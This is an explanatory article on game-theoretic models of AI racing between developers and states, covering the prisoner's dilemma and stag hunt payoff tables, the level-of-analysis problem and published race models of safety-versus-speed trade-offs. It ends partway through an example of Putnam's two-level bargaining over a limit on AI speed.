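# Single-level and multi-level game theory for modelling competition among AI developers and states

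## What a game-theoretic level is, and who the players in AI competition are

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. It applies to competition in AI because the best pace for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic depends on how fast its rivals move. The governments of the United States and China face a similar calculation about each other. Researchers have modelled these situations as games to study whether a race to build ever more capable AI is in anyone's interest, and what could slow one.

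A level in a game-theoretic model is a scale at which people make decisions or at which an analyst counts the results: individual, organisational, national or civilisational. Most formal models of an AI race are single-level. They have one kind of player, either companies or states, and leave out anything inside or above those players. In a multi-level model, players at one level make up players at another, constrain them, or choose their payoffs.

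### A race between two players

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good an outcome is for a player. When two players choose at the same time, a small table can show the whole game.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the payoff table that they think lies behind calls to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They then argue against this reasoning. In the table, players A and B each choose between racing, which is developing at full speed, and pacing, which is holding capability near what safety work can support. The paper labels the second option "does not race". Each cell lists A's payoff first.

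| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, which makes it a dominant strategy, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they paced. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A player who switches to pacing while the other races drops from 2 to 0. Mutual pacing is not an equilibrium, because either player can go from 3 to 4 by switching to racing.

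This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prison sentences. The dilemma arises because racing alone beats mutual pacing, which beats mutual racing, which beats pacing alone. The exact payoffs matter little as long as this order holds.

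But danger can change this order. Suppose each player who races adds an expected loss of L for both players, because an accident with a very capable system would hurt everyone. This is a common hazard, a risk of disaster that falls on every player, whoever causes it. A lone racer now gets 4 − L and the pacing rival gets −L, while two racers get 2 − 2L each. Against a rival who paces, racing is the better choice only if 4 − L is more than 3, which means L is below 1. Against a rival who races, it is the better choice only if 2 − 2L is more than −L, which means L is below 2.

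The game remains a prisoner's dilemma when L is below 1, and pacing is dominant when L is above 2. Between those values, each player does best by matching its rival. At L = 1.5, for instance, a player whose rival paces gets 3 by pacing and 2.5 by racing, while a player whose rival races gets −1 by racing and −1.5 by pacing. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, mutual pacing and mutual racing, and both players prefer the first.

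Game theorists call this second game a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's that the political scientist Kenneth Waltz retells in *Man, the State and War* (1959). Five hungry men agree to trap a stag, a fifth of which would feed each of them. A hare, which would also feed one man, comes within reach of one of them. He grabs it, and the stag escapes. He may have done so only because he suspected that the next man would have left his post for the hare. In the two-hunter version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry, a shared stag is worth 2 to each hunter, a hare is worth 1 whatever the other does, and waiting alone for the stag is worth 0. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, describes the result as a tension between risk and mutual benefit that raises a question of trust.

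Whether a promise to pace needs enforcement depends on which of the two games the players are in. In a prisoner's dilemma it does, because each side would do better by breaking its promise even if it believed the other's. In a stag hunt, a believable promise is enough. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar shift in a richer model of two states. As the harm from losing control of AI rises, the states are no longer forced to race and instead face a problem of trust.

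A and B could be labs (the companies that build the most capable AI systems) or countries, and the arithmetic would be the same. But the size of L and the gap between 3 and 4 depend on whose interests they represent. An executive with a large shareholding, the company as a whole and the country it is based in could each assign different values to the same outcomes.

### The level-of-analysis problem

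Students of international relations ran into this difficulty while trying to explain war. Waltz's *Man, the State and War* sorts their explanations by whether they locate the main cause in human nature, the internal make-up of states, or the system of states, which has no authority above its members. Waltz called these three "images". In a preface to the 2001 edition, he recalled that he had first written "levels of analysis" but changed it on his wife's advice, partly because "levels" makes the choice sound like a matter of what suits the subject and the analyst's preference.

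Waltz used the stag hunt to argue for taking the system seriously. The man who takes the hare need not be wicked or stupid, because the trouble lies partly in the situation. But Waltz did not think the system was a sufficient explanation. He concluded that it provides the framework in which states act, and that without the other two images one cannot know what forces determine policy. He also noted that states are "playing more than one game" at once, which makes it hard to write a single payoff table for a country. A government that wants to survive among rivals also wants prosperity and a certain way of life at home, and the best move in one game may do too much harm in another.

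Singer (1961), in *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, treated the choice of level as a question of method. An analyst who studies the whole international system can see broad patterns, such as coalitions forming and dissolving, but has to assume that all states work much alike, as "black boxes" whose contents do not matter. An analyst who studies individual states can examine how each comes to hold its goals, and so explain more, but has to do far more work and may be tempted to exaggerate the differences between countries. Singer compared the levels to map projections, each of which distorts something but is useful for some purpose. He thought the two levels were about equally good for prediction.

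He warned against changing level halfway through a study. He argued that researchers cannot simply combine findings from different levels, because they must first translate one set into the terms of the other. In a footnote he allowed that a single model might one day cover both levels without losing clarity or consistency, but judged that nobody had yet produced one. Multi-level game theory can be read as an attempt to translate between levels.

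*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) is the best-known demonstration of what a black box can hide. It explains the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 in three ways. Model I treats the government as a unitary actor, a group that counts as one player with one consistent set of preferences. Model II treats what a government does as the output of large organisations following their routines. Model III treats policy as the outcome of bargaining among officials who share power and want different things. Allison compares the problem to watching a chess match on a screen, without seeing who moves the pieces. An observer would naturally assume that one person is moving them in order to win. After several games, the observer might begin to suspect that a loose alliance of organisations is moving them, each following its own routine, or that several people are bargaining over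 every move.

The air strike that President Kennedy did not order shows why this matters to a game theorist. In the longer conference version of the paper, Allison (1968) reports that the president and most of his advisers at first liked the idea of a "surgical" strike on the missile sites. The Air Force drew on its existing contingency plans for dealing with Castro and proposed a much larger strike of up to 500 sorties, meant to guarantee that every missile was destroyed. The general in command of its tactical forces would promise no more than ninety per cent effectiveness for the surgical strike. Air Force planners had classed the missiles as mobile. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts worked out that moving and reassembling one took six days, and the small strike became an option again. A Model I analyst would treat "strike" and "blockade" as the two strategies of one player,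 the United States, but on Allison's account an organisation inside that player had decided what "strike" meant, largely out of habit.

Allison offered the models as perspectives and did not claim that they were tested theory. Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of all three in *Rethinking Allison's Models* and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Only Model III adds players inside the state. The organisations in Model II follow routines and do not weigh their rivals' choices, so an analyst can look inside the state and still not find a game.

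### Who can decide what

The players at the individual level in AI are the staff and executives of the labs. A researcher can take or leave a job, refuse a task, or speak in public. An executive can move computing power between projects and approve or delay a release. Some of these people have taken positions on the speed of the whole field. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement, "Pacing the frontier", from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, and an essay, "We must pace the frontier", by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Signing a statement is an individual's move, even though it does not slow a training run, and a model whose only players are companies cannot include it.

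A lab decides how to divide its effort between capability and safety, when to train and release a system, and whether to publish what it has learned. A lab can restrain only itself, and in the model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), one lab's restraint does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up.

Unlike a lab, a state can license or forbid a kind of development on its own territory, fund it, restrict exports, and sign agreements with other governments. It cannot legislate for a lab abroad. Many models reduce these options to one choice between racing and pausing, which treats the state as a unitary actor. When that simplification is safe is a separate question.

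Unlike all of these, humanity as a whole makes no collective decisions. No office can commit it to a course of action, and no authority above the states can enforce one. It belongs on the list because outcomes affect it. Roussel and colleagues count the loss of control over a superintelligent system as a public cost because it threatens both the developer and the rival. The civilisational level is therefore where an analyst adds up gains and losses, and a model that puts a player there with its own moves includes a player that does not exist.

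### More players, more rounds, more levels

A model can be extended in several ways, and adding players or rounds is easy to mistake for adding a level.

Adding more players of the same kind to a game does not add a level. In Gan's model, more labs make each lab race harder, provided that the hazard from the industry as a whole does not depend on the number of labs, but every player is still a lab. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has a race game in which companies choose each round between a safe step, worth 1 unit of progress, and an unsafe step, worth 1.5 units but with some added risk of a setback. The same mechanism applies to two companies or many, so the game would still have a single level with a hundred companies.

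Repeating a game can change it more deeply and still add no level. In a closely related experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round is not a dilemma. Playing unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players get 2 each, while two safe players get 1 each, so self-interest and joint interest agree. But the risk builds up over a whole race. Two companies that always play safe can expect 59 each, while two that never do can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of escaping a setback that wipes out everything. Once the risk of that setback passes 9 in 68, or about 13 per cent, both would do better if both played safe, but the unsafe step stays tempting in every round. Repetition can therefore create a social dilemma, but it can also help with one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes,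 because players who meet again can reward or punish what the other did last time. In either case, the players are the same two companies throughout.

A model is multi-level if some of its players make up other players, or if some set the payoffs or options of others. Allison's Model III describes the first case. If A in the race table is a lab, and its choice results from bargaining among executives who each have their own payoffs, then the executives and the lab are players at different levels.

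The other test is whether an actor sets payoffs, which means changing the payoff table itself. In any game, one player's choice affects what another receives. If A is pacing, B's decision to race lowers A's payoff from 3 to 0, but B has only picked a column in the existing table. A government with authority over both labs could change the table by imposing a fine of f on racing. Leaving the common hazard aside, racing against a pacing rival would then yield 4 − f, compared with 3 for pacing, and racing against a racing rival would yield 2 − f, compared with 0 for pacing. A fine between 1 and 2 turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, and a fine above 2 makes pacing dominant.

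Those are the same thresholds that the hazard L produced earlier, and the two cases look much the same to the labs. They differ for the modeller because a government chooses the fine f, while L is a fact about the technology that nobody chooses. Writing L into the payoffs leaves the model at a single level, even though the losses fall on all of humanity. A model that takes f as given is also single-level, with one more number in it. It becomes multi-level when the government is a player too, with its own reasons for setting the fine high or low, such as fear of a rival state or pressure from the labs it is supposed to restrain.

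Modellers disagree about whether the additional level is worth including. Defenders of single-level models argue that rivalry among labs or states already explains the pressure to race, and that adding players mostly adds assumptions nobody can check. Critics reply that the choice to race results from interactions among players inside labs and states, and between governments and the firms they regulate, so a model that omits these players will misjudge both the danger and the remedies.

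## The case for one level: AI races between firms or between states

If rivalry alone can push sensible players into taking terrible risks, a modeller has little need to model what happens inside them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how far a very simple model can develop this idea. Its players are "teams", which a reader can take to be companies or governments, and people who model either kind of race still cite the paper as a foundation.

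### Teams that trade safety for speed

Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

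A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. That point rarely decides who wins if the maximum µ is large, but almost always does if µ is close to 0.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level slightly below s − Δ. The follower's AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If the follower holds back, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the leader's success is worth 1 − e to the follower. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it picks s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is bigger than e.

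A leader half a point ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) therefore takes half the possible precautions. If enmity is only 0.5, the same lead is enough for complete safety. The follower loses in both cases, but the outcome becomes dangerous when the follower is close enough to make the leader take fewer precautions.

The paper's oddest result is that the risk of disaster can rise as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and five in twelve, or about 42 per cent, if both teams know both capabilities.

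A team that knows nothing about either side's capability has to choose one level of safety whatever its situation. A small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by half the size of the cut. But half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI would then be less safe. Starting from complete safety, the gain and the loss cancel, so neither team makes the cut. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose, so it has little to lose by cutting safety. For a team that knows its own capability, the best level of safety is half that capability. The stronger team still wins, but the winner's capability averages 4/3, so safety averages only 2/3. When both teams know everything, only the gap between their capabilities matters, and two randomly drawn capabilities are often close.

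Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from true information. But full information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low. Greater enmity always increases the risk. Halving it in the example lowers the risk to about 19 per cent with private information and 23 per cent with full information.

More teams also usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the formulas give a risk of 60 per cent when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and about 67 per cent in the other two cases. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

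### Firms that can watch each other

A team in that model chooses its precautions once and cannot react afterwards, but actual labs can slow down, see what their rivals do, and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, September 2026) allows for this. Two profit-seeking firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero for a pause to one for racing at full speed, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold represents progress in safety research and the institutions around it. It rises at a constant rate g, more slowly than the capability of a racing firm.

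The hazard, or the rate at which a disaster arrives, depends on how far the more capable firm has gone beyond that threshold. If D is the distance, the hazard is

λ(D) = 0 when D ≤ 0, and λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) when D > 0.

Here λ₀ is a jump in danger at the threshold, and φ(D) is a further danger that never falls as the distance grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability A′, earns profit at the rate

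exp(αA − βA′), with α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress makes its profits grow in proportion to α, and its rival's progress makes them shrink in proportion to β. Because α is larger, both firms earn more if they advance together.

What each firm does then depends on a comparison between growth and danger. Racing instead of pacing gives a firm 1 − g extra units of capability per unit of time. If both firms race, the profits of each grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. A leader that slows down alone gives up more growth than that, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress eats into its profits whether it slows or not. These two quantities divide the model into three regions:

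| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not an unconditional race |

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the changing hazard. In the top region, two racing firms expect to earn more than two pacing firms. In the bottom region, a leader gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival never slows. Only a leader gains this way, because if a firm level with a racing rival drops back, the industry's most capable system remains just as dangerous. Even in the bottom region, firms that start far beyond the threshold may go on racing, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

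The paper's illustrative values, α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3, put the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, each firm gets 0.400 per unit of its starting profit if both pace from the threshold, and 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it paces until its rival draws level and then races. It does slightly better by racing from the start, so both firms can remain in a race even though each would get more if they paced together.

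This is the stag hunt again. The prisoner's dilemma disappears because each firm sees at once when the other speeds up and can respond. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing is sustainable exactly when both firms prefer it to racing. In the racing-only region, both firms get higher payoffs from racing together than they would from pacing together. The people who lose are outside the game. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and they note that firms would find it easier to pace if they took social losses into account.

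The dilemma returns if firms see each other's progress only after a delay. In a second version of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them after a fixed lag, so a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. With the same illustrative figures and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula implies that firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is shorter than about 0.61 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. With a longer lag, both firms would still prefer pacing but could not sustain it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding an outside evaluator in the labs, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag.

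The two papers concern different kinds of knowledge, so this advice need not contradict the earlier warning about information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn every team's capability but cannot respond to one another's actions. In the model of hidden capabilities, a firm learns that its rival has stopped cooperating and can punish it. An evaluator who publishes lab capabilities would supply both kinds of knowledge, and neither paper compares their effects.

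### How many firms, and how large a prize

Neither of these models covers how a firm divides limited resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split their resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but slows them down. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster once it arrives.

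In the model, the expected value of reaching AGI also turns negative for the firms once the market exceeds a critical size, yet they keep racing. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so once the others are racing it may as well join and hope to win. On this account, an executive who warns of disaster while spending billions on AI need not be confused or lying.

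The critical size also matters for proposals to limit computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at that size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on precautions. A government that capped computing power in a concentrated market to reduce the risk could therefore increase it.

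Still, more rivals do not mean more danger in every model. In Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it crosses an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding further players makes them less reckless, and only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can be stable. Whether more competitors mean more risk therefore depends on what the players use to compete and how the hazard works.

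Gan estimates the effect of competition by modelling a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs as a group, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 5.8 per cent.

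The figures for the race are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research. Gan then sets the strength of the contest between them so that three self-interested labs would choose that share. The model adds the other half of the comparison and explains why labs would go so fast.

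That account depends on the minimum reduction in accumulated hazard for which anyone would accept an extra month of delay. For the industry as a whole, the minimum is 0.25 per cent, which is the monthly discount rate. A lab acting alone considers only its own stake, though its speed endangers all three labs, and this triples the minimum to 0.75 per cent. Each lab also hopes to take the commercial prize from the others by finishing first, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. The total for each lab is about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times the minimum for the industry.

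Most of that hurdle comes from the prize, but the prize's share of the danger is less certain. If Gan removes the contest first and leaves the labs' disregard for one another in place, the chance of catastrophe falls to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the contest after the disregard closes only 39 per cent, because the two forces magnify each other. The result also depends on the assumed risk of a full-speed race. If that risk starts at 25 per cent, those shares fall to 69 and 20 per cent. If it starts below about 12 per cent, no contest would lead the labs to put half their computing power into research, so the calibration fails. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, but those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, and one that did should be higher.

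Under the common rule, labs put only 0.06 per cent of their computing power into capability research, which is nearly a halt. They finish within six years only because their computing power doubles every six months. If the rule is allowed to add at most a year of delay, labs under the best version finish in 30 months, with a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe. That result may be a better guide to what a politically possible rule could do, though it rests on the same inputs.

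The models of firms differ on how much one careful lab can achieve. Dziuda and her co-authors find that a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. When one of the three labs adopts the near-halt, the other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That fall is about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three labs.

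Devoting more computing power to safety helps less than one might expect, for a similar reason. If all three labs raised safety's share of their computing power from a twentieth to a quarter, they would also put more into capability, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6 per cent. Under the common rule, with the same share for safety, it would be 4.1 per cent. Gan uses this comparison to assess the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed.

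In this model, the labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of whatever it added to the shared knowledge. But Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

### Two states and a superintelligence

Roussel and colleagues model two rival states. Each chooses either to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every economically relevant task. If the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If anyone loses control of the system, both states get −C. This payoff removes a limit in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a disaster could never be worse than the victory of the most hated rival.

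In the model, a state that races and wins keeps control with probability s, which the paper sets at 0.85, while a state that pauses and wins always keeps control. If both states race or both pause, a frontrunner with a lead of Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where σ is the amount of uncertainty in the contest and e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1−s)/σ).

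With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and two equally capable states, each wins half the time if both pause, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races alone, its odds of winning rise to about 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.695 − 0.123C. This falls below 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.59. Above that value, mutual pausing is stable because neither state gains by racing alone.

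A state must fear catastrophe much more to pause when its rival races. If both race, each expects a payoff of 0.425 − 0.15C. A state that pauses alone expects about 0.182 − 0.123C. It gives up most of its chance of winning but reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12.3 per cent, since the racer will probably win anyway. Pausing alone is better only if C is above about 8.86, which means the government must think losing control is nearly nine times as bad as a safe victory is good.

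Roussel and colleagues call the resulting situations "worlds". Three of them appear when capability is equal:

| Cost of losing control, C | World | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.59 | Preemption | Both race |
| Between about 1.59 and 8.86 | Trust | Both pause or both race |
| Above about 8.86 | Safe Harmony | Both pause |

The fourth, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead of the other. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. For that lead, the paper's formulas imply that when C is between about 1.35 and 3.56, it is rational for the frontrunner to pause even if the laggard races, and the laggard does race because the pause gives it an opening.

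The thresholds are sensitive to assumptions that nobody can measure well. The 15 per cent chance of losing control is the paper's own estimate, drawn from surveys of researchers. At 5 per cent, with everything else the same, mutual pausing at equal capability would need C above about 2.9, and pausing alone would need C above about 5.2. The uncertainty σ matters even more. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers the original thresholds to about 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. In the formulas, σ represents only doubt about which of the two states wins, since one always does, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

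*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, gives a simpler dividing line. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a lower chance, x, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

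A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected reward. If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, the dividing line is c = 1.8.

Raising c further never makes restraint the best reply to an accelerating rival. One accelerating country is enough to bring the full harm on both, so the other does not reduce that harm by holding back and gives up part of its chance of being first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a side that pauses alone might still win, and then there is no catastrophe, so enough fear makes a pause worthwhile whatever the rival does. Mutual restraint becomes possible under the same conditions in both models, but only in Roussel and colleagues' model can enough danger make trust in the other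 side unnecessary. This difference comes from one assumption about how risk adds up.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives and earn some return on their investment in the meantime. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, and c = 1 in the example above, mutual restraint is stable as long as a country earns at least about 0.09 more per round from ordinary development than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn 0.8 more. Governments that think AGI is close therefore have less reason to hold back, even if they agree about the danger.

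Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, reports more pessimistic results. In Root's model, the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in the one-round game both countries choose sabotage. Adding new weapons, pre-emptive strikes or repeated play makes the rivalry less stable, whereas in Abraham and colleagues' model repetition can support restraint. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. In all three models of states, danger to both sides can therefore make it possible to end the race.

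### What the modellers gain by stopping at one level

The best argument for these models is that a reader can find out why their conclusions differ. A reader can change the 15 per cent in Roussel and colleagues' formulas and recalculate the thresholds with a pocket calculator. Their conclusion differs from RAND's because of a single line in the payoffs. A model that also included executives, regulators, voters and allied governments might be more realistic, but a critic would have trouble finding the assumption responsible for its conclusion.

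Abraham and colleagues defend using only a few parameters on similar grounds. They want a common basis for distinguishing the dangers of the technology itself from those created by incentives, because international agreements could address the incentives. Roussel and colleagues add that extra complexity can make a model harder to understand and less widely applicable.

A simple model can also be applied to both firms and states. Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that their players are firms, but that the results "might also apply to US-China AI competition". Abraham and colleagues discuss the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* as countries, while Fudenberg and Koh discuss them as developers. If the same few forces produce a race at either scale, an analyst can learn something about both from one model.

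But, as with the simple race table, the payoffs depend on who is playing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm loses its future profits in a disaster. A government would presumably also count the lives of its citizens, which by the paper's reasoning would make pacing easier to sustain. But a state may also care much more than a firm about a rival's gains, which would make pacing harder to sustain. The same three regions could therefore apply to states, with states in a different region than firms.

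Agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than it looks. In nearly all of them, a large enough shared danger makes restraint possible, but all of them build a shared danger into the payoffs and assume that the players see it accurately. Models with different assumptions reach different conclusions, for example about the effect of extra competitors or better information. Together, the models show that rivalry is sufficient for a dangerous race under conditions that many people find plausible, but they cannot show that rivalry drives the actual race, because none of them tests that explanation against another.

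The modellers recognise that their models leave things out. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, but set aside the tactics of firms by assuming that countries guide them. Roussel and colleagues list "nested games" among their model's limitations. These are the games that people inside a nation play with one another, much like the bargaining in Allison's Model III. Their example is the United States, where a governing party faces a presidential election every four years and may make choices that help it at the polls but harm the country later.

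A defender can reply that the state's payoffs already include such pressures, which is sometimes a reasonable assumption. The paper's own evidence that a moratorium is becoming more likely shows the problem with assuming this. Roussel and colleagues argue that C is rising because states increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI a risk to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments set up after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. The institutes are at least government actions, but the people who signed the letter or answered the poll, like the lab employees who called for pacing, are not players in the game and cannot affect C.

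## International bargaining under domestic politics

Suppose an American president thinks losing control of AI would be five times as bad as a safe victory would be good, while the senators whose votes a treaty needs think it would be only as bad as the victory would be good. In Roussel and colleagues' model of two equally capable states, a mutual pause is stable if governments hold the president's view and unstable if they hold the senators'. To choose a single value of C for the United States, a modeller has to know how the president and the senators deal with their disagreement.

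The usual starting point for this problem is the two-level game, from Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). A national leader sits at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers. A move that makes sense at one table can be a disaster at the other, but the leader has to choose one policy for both.

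Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. Powerful people in each country opposed these policies. But each government contained a faction that already wanted what the other countries were demanding, and the summit enabled these factions to win arguments they had been losing at home. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, posed as reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he privately favoured the stimulus. Putnam argues that neither foreign pressure nor domestic politics alone would have produced these policies.

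### Ratification and win-sets

Putnam divides a negotiation into two stages. At Level I, the negotiators reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents decide whether to ratify it. They can only accept or reject it, because any amendment reopens the talks. A country's win-set is the set of agreements that its constituents would prefer to no agreement. An agreement is possible only where the two win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely.

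Ratification can be informal, without a vote in parliament. If a government agrees on an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund but trade unions then refuse to cooperate, Putnam counts that as failed ratification. By the same reasoning, a lab that could keep inspectors out of its data centres would have some power to ratify an AI agreement, even if the constitution gave it no such role.

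The size of a win-set depends first on what constituents stand to lose without a deal. Those who are comfortable with the status quo will accept few agreements, which is one reason Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries like the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains.

Disagreement at home can make a win-set larger. Suppose option A is a cap on the size of training runs and option B is compulsory testing before release. In Putnam's example, 45 per cent of constituents would accept only A, 45 per cent would accept only B, and the other 10 per cent prefer B but would accept either. Each option then beats no agreement by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can agree to whichever one the other country prefers. If 90 per cent would accept only A and 10 per cent would accept either, B fails, so the negotiator for this more united country has less room to bargain. Disagreement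 has this effect only when people want different kinds of deal. When they all want the same thing and differ only on how hard to push for it, hardliners make a deal less likely.

Domestic institutions also affect which agreements can be ratified. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. A negotiator can try to win over undecided senators, as the Carter White House did by offering them public works projects in return for supporting the Panama Canal treaty. A concession helps ratification only if it changes a decisive vote, and one that is worth a great deal to the country may change none. A negotiator can also use a foreign deal to offer domestic groups something that domestic policy alone could not. At Bonn, some opponents of higher oil prices would accept them in return for export jobs, which only faster growth abroad could provide.

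The negotiator can also veto a deal that lies inside both sides' win-sets. Putnam cites evidence that about 80 per cent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Versailles treaty in 1919 with certain reservations. Britain and France could also accept these reservations, but President Wilson refused.

### A limit on the speed of AI

In a simple example, limits on AI development range from 0 (no limit, the status quo) to 10 (a full pause). The negotiator's ideal limit is 6, while the ratifier, whose approval the negotiator needs, has an ideal of 3. Each prefers whichever limit is closer to its ideal. The status quo is 3 points from the ratifier's ideal, so the ratifier accepts anything from 0 to 6. The negotiator can therefore get a limit of 6 ratified, but only barely, because the ratifier is indifferent between that limit and no deal.

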